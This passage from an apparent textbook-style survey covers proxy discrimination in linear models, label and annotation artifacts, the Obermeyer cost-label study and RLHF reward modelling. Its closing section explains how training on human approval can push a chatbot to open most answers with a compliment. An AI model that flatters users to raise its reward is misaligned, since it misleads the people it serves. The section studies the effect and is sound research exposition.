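Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for proxies inside a linear model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. They define a component as any sum

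P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1,

so it can include all, part or none of each term. With Z as the protected attribute, the model has proxy use if one component passes two thresholds at once:

association: Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z)) ≥ ε

influence: Var(P) / Var(Ŷ) ≥ δ.

They recommend against setting either threshold much higher than 0.05.

To see where the definitions disagree, take a lender that predicts y, how much of a loan an applicant will repay. Let a be +1 for one racial group and −1 for another of the same size, and let p be a number describing the applicant's postcode, with higher values for richer areas. Because of segregation, p = a + n. All quantities are differences from their averages, and n and the other noise terms are independent with variance 1. Here are three invented reasons why the postcode might predict repayment:

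- **Layoffs.** Employers lay off members of one group first, and the lender has no record of layoffs, so y = a + noise.
- **Floods.** Floods in poorer areas leave people of any race unable to repay, so y = p + noise.
- **Living costs.** Richer areas are more expensive, but employers there pay more. Income is x = a + p + noise, and repayment depends on what is left after living costs, so y = x − p + noise.

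| Case | Score trained without race | Omitted-variable account | Kilbertus and colleagues | Yeom and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoffs | 0.5p | Proxy (weight falls to 0 with race) | Discrimination | Proxy use |
| Floods | p | No proxy (weight stays at 1) | Discrimination | Proxy use |
| Living costs | x − p | No proxy (weights stay the same) | No discrimination | Proxy use |

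The layoffs model uses a proxy under all three definitions. In the floods case, the postcode is not a proxy under the omitted-variable account, because it predicts repayment equally well within each group. It can be one under the definition of Kilbertus and colleagues, because moving an applicant to another postcode would change the score. However, they only count a variable as a proxy if someone has decided that it should not affect the prediction, so the postcode would not count for a lender who thinks flood risk is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

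In the living-costs case, moving to a richer area raises income and living costs by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. Deleting the postcode would make things worse, because the best score using only income, 0.5x, changes when someone moves and has an association with race of 0.67 instead of 0.5. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is a safe remedy if the proxy has no effect on the other inputs, but here the postcode affects income.

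The thresholds of Yeom and colleagues catch all three models because in each case the whole score has an association of 0.5 with race and an influence of 1. Their definition never looks at the label, so it can't tell a postcode that predicts floods from one that predicts layoffs. They do let a developer declare one variable exempt, with the condition that it must not combine with other inputs into a much stronger proxy. But exempting the postcode would clear the layoffs model along with the floods model. In the living-costs model it would clear nothing, because income alone has an association of 0.67 and an influence of 3. (Influence can exceed 1 when other terms cancel part of a component.)

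Yeom and colleagues' test can also be more lenient than the others. If the postcode contributes only a thousandth of a score's variance, and the rest of the score is unrelated to race, no component passes both thresholds when both are set at 0.05, even if the postcode's whole contribution comes from race.

The omitted-variable account seems closest to what people usually mean when they say a model uses postcode "as a proxy for race". The definition of Kilbertus and colleagues suits someone who objects to the postcode affecting the score at all, but it needs a correct causal graph, which generally can't be worked out from data alone. Yeom and colleagues offer a way to find suspicious parts of a model, but someone then has to find out why those parts are predictive.

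### Fitting the model with and without the attribute

An auditor can use the omitted-variable account to test for proxy use by fitting the model to the same data with and without race, then comparing the weights on the postcode. Suppose that floods and layoffs both matter, so that y = p + a + noise. The weight on the postcode is 1.5 without race and 1 with it, so a third of the original weight came from the postcode acting as a proxy for race.

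An auditor who can't retrain a company's model can apply a similar test to its outputs. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, tested 34 car insurers in Illinois using quotes for the same imaginary driver (a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry) in 923 zip codes. They modelled each company's prices using average insurance losses in the area, then added a marker for areas where at least half of the residents were not white and checked whether the weight on losses changed. With the standard formula, the change was not significant for any company. But that formula treats the two regressions as independent, which greatly overstates the uncertainty because both use exactly the same prices. With a corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 companies, and for 16 it exceeded Huang and Hooker's chosen threshold of 10%.

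This is a reason to investigate those 16 companies, but it doesn't prove that any of them used losses as a proxy for race. They may also use approved rating factors that the auditors couldn't observe. If those factors correlate with race, adding the marker could change the weight on losses even without proxy use.

The test's result also depends on the training method. Tschantz gives the example of two inputs that are always equal. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either input a weight of 1 on its own and 0.5 when both are present. An auditor would then find that whichever input came first was a proxy for the other. With lasso regression, either weight could drop to zero more or less arbitrarily.

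In a non-linear model there may be no single weight to compare. A neural network could use the postcode heavily for applicants with low incomes and ignore it for everyone else. The auditor therefore has to choose how to measure the network's reliance on it, and different measures can give different results. An average can also hide a proxy that identifies only a few people, such as Sharma's example of a variable that is 1 for some members of a group and 0 for everybody else.

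The biggest practical problem is that lenders often have no record of race and usually estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses. Suppose in the layoffs case the auditor has an estimate of a with an independent error of variance 1. Adding this estimate reduces the weight on the postcode from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas adding the true attribute would reduce it to 0. The auditor would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the weight had nothing to do with race. If the estimate is itself based on addresses, its errors will also be related to the postcode, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

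### Proxies made of several inputs

Testing one variable at a time can miss a proxy that several inputs form together. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulates a model with three inputs, two of which jointly act as a proxy. Removing one of the two and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Yeom and colleagues found a much larger joint proxy in real data. Their dataset covered 1,994 American communities and combined the 1990 census with FBI crime figures from 1995. They removed the variables that directly measure race and those with missing values, which left 90 inputs, then trained a linear model to predict each community's rate of violent crime, as a naive attempt at predictive policing might. The protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate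 and 0.65 with the model's predictions.

The input most strongly associated with race had an association of 0.73, but the search found a component made of 58 of the 90 inputs with an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Deleting that input would have left most of this proxy in place, and Yeom and colleagues found that exempting any one variable made little difference. The with-and-without test could also miss the proxy, because restoring race might change each of the 58 weights only slightly.

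Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that its variance was 14.5 times that of the predictions. Other inputs cancelled most of that variation before it reached the final score, so it is debatable whether this should count as proxy use. The 58-input component is a more convincing example.

Not every model contains strong proxies. Yeom and colleagues also studied the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used to rate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. It has eight inputs, including age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. At an association threshold of 0.05, the strongest proxy for race had an influence below 0.01. However, they didn't have the police model, so they tested a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. They could have missed a proxy in the variation it didn't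 explain.

### Race in medical images

A hospital can delete the race column from its data, but nobody knows what to remove from an X-ray to hide the patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can accurately predict patients' race from medical images, including chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. This surprised many researchers, partly because racial categories are imprecise.

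The result doesn't hold equally for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer well. They seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups, so these predictions were themselves partly a shortcut.

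*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images or addresses. In Tschantz's terms, these studies are about capacity. Showing that a model trained to diagnose disease uses race would need a separate test.

### Should developers use the attribute?

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose using the protected attribute in order to remove its influence. The developer trains the model with race included, so the postcode keeps only the weight it earns on its own. When the model scores applicants, the developer gives everyone the same average value for race. In the case where floods and layoffs both matter, the options compare as follows:

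| Inputs | Score | Average squared error | Gap between the groups' average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode and race | p + a | 1 | 4 |
| Postcode only | 1.5p | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both in training, then race set to its average | p | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The method is far more accurate than deleting the postcode, the comparison Pope and Sydnor make. It is less accurate than the model that only leaves out race, but that model gets its advantage by using the postcode as a proxy for race. A gap of 2 remains because one group lives in areas with more floods. People who object to the effects of segregation itself may find this unsatisfactory.

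Yang and Dobbie support this general approach for courts because it works even if every input correlates with race. They propose two algorithms that remove both the direct effect of race and its effect through proxies. In data from New York City, both would have led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than commonly used algorithms. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, list similar models as a possible remedy, along with requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups. The with-and-without test requires such data to be run properly.

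Opponents of using the attribute still have several reasons to forbid it. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argue that considering someone's membership in a protected group is a harm in itself under American employment law, whatever its effect on the result. Others worry that openly using race reinforces negative attitudes, even when the statistics are accurate. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) describes a legal and moral norm that people should use race and sex sparingly, if at all, when making predictions. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warns that American courts have increasingly rejected formal weights for race regardless of their purpose, so even a correction meant to help a minority could be illegal.

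Yang and Dobbie reply that their algorithms don't treat anyone differently because of race. In one sense, this is also true of the averaging method, because changing an applicant's recorded race would not change the score. But race helped determine the weights during training, and a court might object to that. Forbidding the attribute is legally uncertain too. Fagan writes that American law has no clear test for proxies, and suggests that decision-makers choose the tool with the weakest total proxy power.

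Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy as a compromise instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age, so a lender could cap long histories to make them reveal less. Sharma's general method trains a second model to make such corrections. On synthetic and public data, the adjusted variables revealed less about the protected group, and keeping them gave better predictions than deleting them. The lender doesn't need the protected attribute to score applicants but does need it to train the correction, so the method doesn't avoid the dispute.

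The objections are weaker if an auditor collects the attribute only for testing and the lender never trains on it. Applicants would still have to reveal their race, and some might reasonably distrust a promise about how it would be used. If the auditor found a proxy, the lender would still have to decide whether to delete, adjust or defend it.

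## How labels come to record the labeller

A model with all the relevant inputs can still go wrong if the labels contain mistakes that the inputs predict. Suppose a worker labels 1,000 online comments as insulting or harmless. Half are insults, and the worker labels all of those correctly, but also labels 100 harmless comments as insulting because they contain a swear word, as in "that was bloody brilliant".

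A model could learn to label a comment an insult only if it is one. All 1,000 of its labels would then be correct, but only 900 would match the worker's. It could instead learn to copy the worker by labelling a comment an insult if it is one or if it contains a swear word. This would match all 1,000 of the worker's labels, 100 of which are wrong. If the same worker labels the held-out comments, the model that copies the worker will score 100% and the correct model 90%, so a developer who goes by the score will choose the copy.

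Now suppose that the worker doesn't mind swearing but presses the wrong button for 10% of the comments, at random. The truthful rule again agrees with about 90% of the labels, but this time no other rule can be expected to do better on fresh comments. A rule that departs from the truth on a fraction d of the comments will agree with a share of the labels equal to

0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.9 − 0.8d,

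which is highest when d is zero. The copying rule departs from the truth on 10% of comments, so it agrees with 82% of the labels.

| Rule | Agreement if the worker mislabels harmless swearing | Agreement if the worker slips at random | Comments it gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying | 100% | 82% | 90% |

The rule the model learns depends on whether the inputs predict the labelling errors. A developer can't infer the rule from the error rate, which is 10% in both cases.

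Most real labellers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 400 harmless comments contain a swear word, and the worker mislabels a quarter of them. The 100 errors still follow a pattern, but each of these comments is now more likely to be labelled correctly than not. The truthful rule again fits the labels better, agreeing with 90% of them against 70% for the copying rule. The copying rule fits better only when the worker mislabels more than half of these comments.

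The pattern can do harm before that point if the model gives probabilities. It will give a harmless comment with a swear word a 25% chance of being an insult, and a website that hides every comment scored above 20% will hide all 400 comments.

### Don't networks tolerate bad labels?

Neural networks can cope with a huge number of labelling mistakes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled pictures for each correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, where pure chance would give 10.1. The best network still got 91% of the test digits right. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used. Human labellers are far more accurate than this, so it might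 seem that their mistakes should do a model little harm.

Random wrong labels do little damage because they push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way. But the network needs more data as the share of wrong labels grows. With ten random labels per correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with fifty it needed about 10,000.

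Rolnick and colleagues also tried less even noise, for instance by giving most of the wrong labels to the digit most easily confused with the right one. The networks still performed well, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one. But in every experiment, the wrong label could depend on the picture's true class "but not on the image itself". The correct label was therefore the most likely one for every kind of picture, as it is when the worker makes random mistakes.

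Suppose instead that a labeller had labelled every seven written with a crossbar as a one. The most common label for crossed sevens would be "one", and a network that learned the labels well would classify them as ones. Because the errors are consistent, more data labelled this way would only make the network more confident. Rolnick and colleagues chose to model unreliable labels as a random process and not as the work of an adversary. That is reasonable for many datasets, but a labeller who isn't an adversary can still make predictable mistakes out of habit.

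The networks were also scored against correct labels, which a developer with only the worker's labels can't do. So the experiments address the worry about careless labellers, but not the worry about those who make consistent errors.

### Writing habits

In many text datasets, workers write and label the examples. A model can then pick up the way they write even if every label is correct.

The best-known case is natural language inference, the task in which Kaushik and colleagues had BERT compare two sentences. The Stanford dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. To make them, workers read a photograph's caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. A later dataset, MultiNLI (or MNLI), used the same procedure with more varied texts.

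A hypothesis on its own shouldn't reveal its label. Whether "a boy is crying" is true depends on the premise, which in SNLI is a photo caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

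Most of the clues came from workers trying to get through the job quickly. An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal" or "beach" to "outdoors". For a possibly true sentence, workers often added a reason or an adjective that the caption didn't mention. For a false one, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or described people as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were of the possibly true kind, and a similar share of those with five words or fewer were true.

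Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. Workers saw an example caption about two dogs running through a field. The true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the possibly true one described the puppies running "to catch a stick". The words "animals" and "outdoors" became typical of the true sentences workers wrote, and giving a purpose became typical of the possibly true ones. The researchers call patterns like these annotation artifacts.

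They then split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard examples could also be harder to reason about, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the overall score overstated the model's ability to do inference.

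In the swearing case, the worker mislabelled some comments, but Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The sentence "nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a park. The problem is the selection of sentences. People who aren't being paid to write contradictions use the word "nobody" for other purposes, so a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

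Artifacts are difficult to delete. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the remaining examples with "no" will be labelled entailment or neutral, so the word becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Removing all the easy examples would also remove useful ones, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) later found, in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, that BERT learns to use such clues early in its training on MNLI. They ranked words by how strongly each was associated with one label. In about half of the training examples, at least one of the two words with the most influence on BERT's answer was in the top 5% of this ranking. These were often words like "not" or "only", or numbers.

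### Recognising who wrote the question

Some clues come from habits that all the workers share. Others come from the habits of individual workers, which matter most when a few workers write most of a dataset.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, used BERT to test this on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They knew which worker had written each example in all three datasets.

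The first experiment added the writer's ID to the text of each example. The ID would be useless if the task tested only science or common sense. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA was small enough that it could be due to chance. An ID could help if, for example, one writer usually made the right option the longest.

In practice a model doesn't receive the writer's ID, so they next trained BERT to predict from the text which of the five most productive writers, if any, wrote it. It identified the CommonsenseQA writers very well, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. (F1 combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. The maximum is 1.) On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.8 for the writer who produced 24% of the questions. On MNLI, the scores were all below 0.5.

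Finally, they tested BERT on examples from writers who were absent from its training data. They took five less productive writers at a time, removed their examples from training and tested only on those examples. The last column of the table compares the result with that on a random test set of the same size, for five such groups.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
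| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −12.4 to −23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

On OpenBookQA, an ordinary held-out test would have overstated accuracy on new writers by at least 12 points every time. The CommonsenseQA figures are too noisy to conclude much from, because each test set had fewer than about 100 questions.

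A drop in accuracy could also mean that the new writers asked harder questions. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size fixed. If the questions were only harder, training on a few of them shouldn't help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked information specific to that writer. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there mostly reflected difficulty. MNLI is much larger, and no small group of writers dominates it.

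### Workers who take shortcuts

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) examined whether cognitive heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use to save effort, could explain why some people leave stronger traces in the data than others.

They paid 73 workers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The instructions asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. The researchers recorded the time each worker spent and every key they pressed, and calculated several signs of low effort:

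- The worker spent little time on the question or wrote very little.
- The first option the worker typed was the correct one, which is likely to happen when someone writes down the answer before thinking of alternatives.
- The answer came from the first or last sentence of the passage.
- The worker reused the same wording from question to question or copied it from the passage.

None of these signs of low effort proves that someone took a shortcut, since a fast writer may just be good at the job. As a check, 49 of the workers took tests of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which psychologists use to measure how readily people go with their first thought. The signs correlated moderately with the test scores, and a combined measure correlated best.

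Despite the instructions, a model that wasn't given the passage answered 42% of the questions correctly, and one that wasn't given the question answered 59% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. These models did best on questions from the workers with the strongest signs of low effort. The same was true, for all but one of the signs, in 1,982 questions that other researchers had collected from other kinds of text. Low effort was also widespread, so removing a few bad workers wouldn't have solved the problem. When Malaviya and colleagues took the top quarter of workers on each of six signs, 68% of workers were in at least one of these groups.

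They then trained models on questions from the third of workers with the strongest signs and tested them on questions from the other workers. When they chose that third by the combined measure, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. The gap was similar for most individual signs, but there was no gap for reused wording.

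The gap of 3.5 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it may come from the test and not from the training. The first group of models was tested only on questions from the more careful workers, and the researchers found in their own reading of the data that those questions more often required combining several sentences. The test set for the models trained on random workers included some of the easy questions. The finding that low-effort questions are easier to answer without the full input isn't affected by this difference in test sets.

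### Cost in place of medical need

The labeller can also be an institution whose records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such programs are applied to about 200 million people a year.

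The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. Its inputs were a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. This was a natural choice because sicker people generally cost more, insurers already have the figures, and one purpose of the extra care was to save money.

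Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Testing the program on held-out costs, even separately by race, would therefore have revealed little wrong.

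Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile for the extra care. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of about 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

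These results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 per year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference. Its predictions reflect how much care the system gave people, just as the copying rule reflects how a worker reacts to swearing.

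To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. The inputs again excluded race. The table shows the patients that two of these models placed in the top 3%.

| Label in training | Share of all costs that these patients accounted for | Share of these patients who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
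| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

As expected, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, and Black patients made up nearly twice the share of those it selected. In a separate simulation with the commercial scores, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients near the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

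Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors saw the records of patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

None of this makes cost a bad label for every purpose. An insurer that wants to set next year's budget should predict cost.

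### Hiding part of the input

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input test. A developer removes part of every example, trains a new model on what is left and tests it. If the model beats guessing when the missing part should be essential, the data contain clues that they shouldn't. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-5 medical questions without the images, although they didn't retrain it.

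A bad score from a model given only part of the input doesn't show that the data are clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with a version of SNLI that has one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant that the hypothesis was true, A with F meant that it was false, and A with D meant neither. The other combinations worked in the same way, so that each code word appeared equally often with all three labels. Neither code word alone helps predict the label, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the sentences.

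They found a milder version in the real data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypotheses alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the classifier could now solve 15% of the cases that had looked hard. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two. But captions that end in "camera" often describe children smiling at one, and the training data paired these captions with false sentences about crying.

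A good score from a partial-input baseline shows that a model could do well without the rest of the input, but a model given the full input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that were likely to contain artifacts and edited the premises by hand so that a different label became correct. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false under the original premise, in which she walked an ox through a green field. They rewrote the premise to put her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "false".

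They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on 300 such pairs from SNLI without any further training. It got about 73% right, while a simple classifier based on words and short phrases got 16%, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premises. But it was right only 42% of the time when the change took a sentence from possibly true to definitely true. On 300 pairs from a related task, it scored about 75%. The paper's title is a bit too confident given the 42%, but its main conclusion seems right that a partial-input test is a warning about the data and that the model needs to be tested separately.

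### Editing the clue out

These results come from 2018 to 2022, and researchers can now test a trained classifier more directly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search for superficial patterns. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false of a given text. The program keeps only those associated with a particular label in both of two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the program measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

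On MNLI, the search found ten patterns, including the ones already known: negation for contradictions, long hypotheses for the neutral label and shared words for true sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on a pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though this raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. So a model doesn't necessarily rely on a strong artifact in its training data, and two models trained on the same data can rely on different artifacts.

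The method also passed a control test on film reviews, where words like "awful" go with the negative label because they express the opinion that the label is meant to record. The search found such words, but the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns that the search could test by editing.

BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller than current language models. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use, so the method could be checked against known results. The counts of nine and six are therefore weak evidence about the largest models, although the method could be applied to any classifier that gives probabilities. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the search on human preferences between model answers and found patterns of length, formatting and apology, but didn't test whether any model uses them.

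The search can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes things like tone. The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 edited examples, 94 still had the right label. Finally, the method takes the labels as given, so it would not have revealed that cost of care was the wrong label, because the features in the insurance claims were sensible.

### Asking different people

Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test examples. For labels, the equivalent is to have new people label the held-out set. This exposes a model that has learned the habits of particular individuals, but only if the new people don't share those habits.

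In the example with the swear words, suppose a second worker labels the same 1,000 comments and mistakes only 20 of the 100 harmless ones for insults. The truthful rule now agrees with 98% of the labels and the copying rule with 92%, so the truthful rule scores higher. If the second worker mistakes 60 of them for insults, the truthful rule agrees with 94% and the copying rule still scores higher, with 96%. New labellers reverse the ranking only if they repeat fewer than half of the first worker's mistakes.

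BERT did about as well on MNLI examples from new writers as on examples from writers it had seen in training. Yet a model could predict the label from the hypothesis alone more than half the time. The new writers probably had the same habits as the old ones, because the hundreds of workers all had the same task and the same incentive to finish quickly. To expose those habits, a developer would have to change the instructions as well as the writers, or use sentences that nobody wrote for the dataset.

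A second hospital would be no better as a check on the cost label if it, too, spent less on equally sick Black patients.

### Measuring the target another way

The most convincing check is to compare the model's predictions with a measure of the target that doesn't come from the same labelling process. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had blood tests and diagnoses as well as medical bills.

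A study of knee pain used a different measure as the label. Doctors grade the severity of osteoarthritis from X-rays, and patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than others with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the grades may leave out something inside it. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' grades can't show which explanation is right, because it will miss whatever the doctors miss.

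Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, instead trained a network to predict how much pain patients reported. They trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They then measured the racial gap in pain that remained among patients with the same severity, judged first by the doctors' grades and then by the network's score.

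*Assessing Pain Research*, another review, reports that the network's score accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard measures did, and predicted pain 61% better. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to correspond to visible features of the knee that the grading system leaves out. The review calls this result uncommon because models trained on medical data more often preserve disparities than reduce them. The network's success was partly due to the racial and economic diversity of the people in its training data.

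Another possible explanation follows from the work of Gichoya and colleagues. If a network can recognise race from a knee X-ray, as other networks can from chest X-rays, it could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. Its score would then account for the racial gap in pain even if all the extra pain came from stress. One way to test this is to check whether the score predicts pain among patients of the same race, where recognising race is no help.

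Patients are labellers too, and two people with the same damage may describe their pain differently. Their reports are still useful because the errors in them probably differ from those in the doctors' grades, and a network that learned only the doctors' blind spots wouldn't predict the reports well. In the cost study, the count of chronic conditions isn't fully independent of cost, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor is likely to have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills. The count may therefore understate how ill the Black patients were. Blood pressure and blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but patients still have to come in for them.

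An independent measure is usually expensive, so a developer may only be able to afford it for a small sample. That can be enough to tell predictable mistakes from random ones. If a careful panel reviewed 100 of the 1,000 comments, it would find about ten wrong labels in either case. If the mistakes were random, about half would be insults marked as harmless, and the ten comments would have little in common. The other worker's mistakes would all be harmless comments that contained a swear word and were marked as insults. A habit that affected only one comment in 500 would probably not show up in the sample.

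The panel also has to be right about what counts as an insult. Whether a comment is insulting depends partly on how people take it, whereas blood pressure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The panel might agree with the worker about some of the swearing. The same difficulty arises when the label is a person's approval of a model's answer.

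## Human approval as a label

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The choices are labels for the target, which is usually the quality of the answer, and people may judge quality badly.

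### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer y to a question x a score, r(x, y). The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices that people made. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one question would not change P. Scores for answers to different questions are therefore not comparable.

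The developer then trains the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this training. The new probability of an answer, π(y | x), is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original chatbot.

To apply this formula to a weak cue, suppose that answers opening with a compliment win 60% of comparisons against equally good answers without one, and that the original chatbot opens 5% of its answers this way. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a lead of log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. Training then multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.41/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β.

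| Strength of the penalty, β | Answers that open with a compliment |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

(This assumes that answers with compliments are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Real training may also stop well short of the ideal result.)

When a reward model only predicts which answer people will choose, a compliment's 0.41-point lead rarely changes the prediction, because most pairs of answers differ in more important ways. But a chatbot trained to raise its reward score can add a compliment to any answer. The argument for keeping an unintuitive dependency holds only if new data resembles the old, and training the chatbot changes the data.

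### Do people like the cue, or only the reward model?

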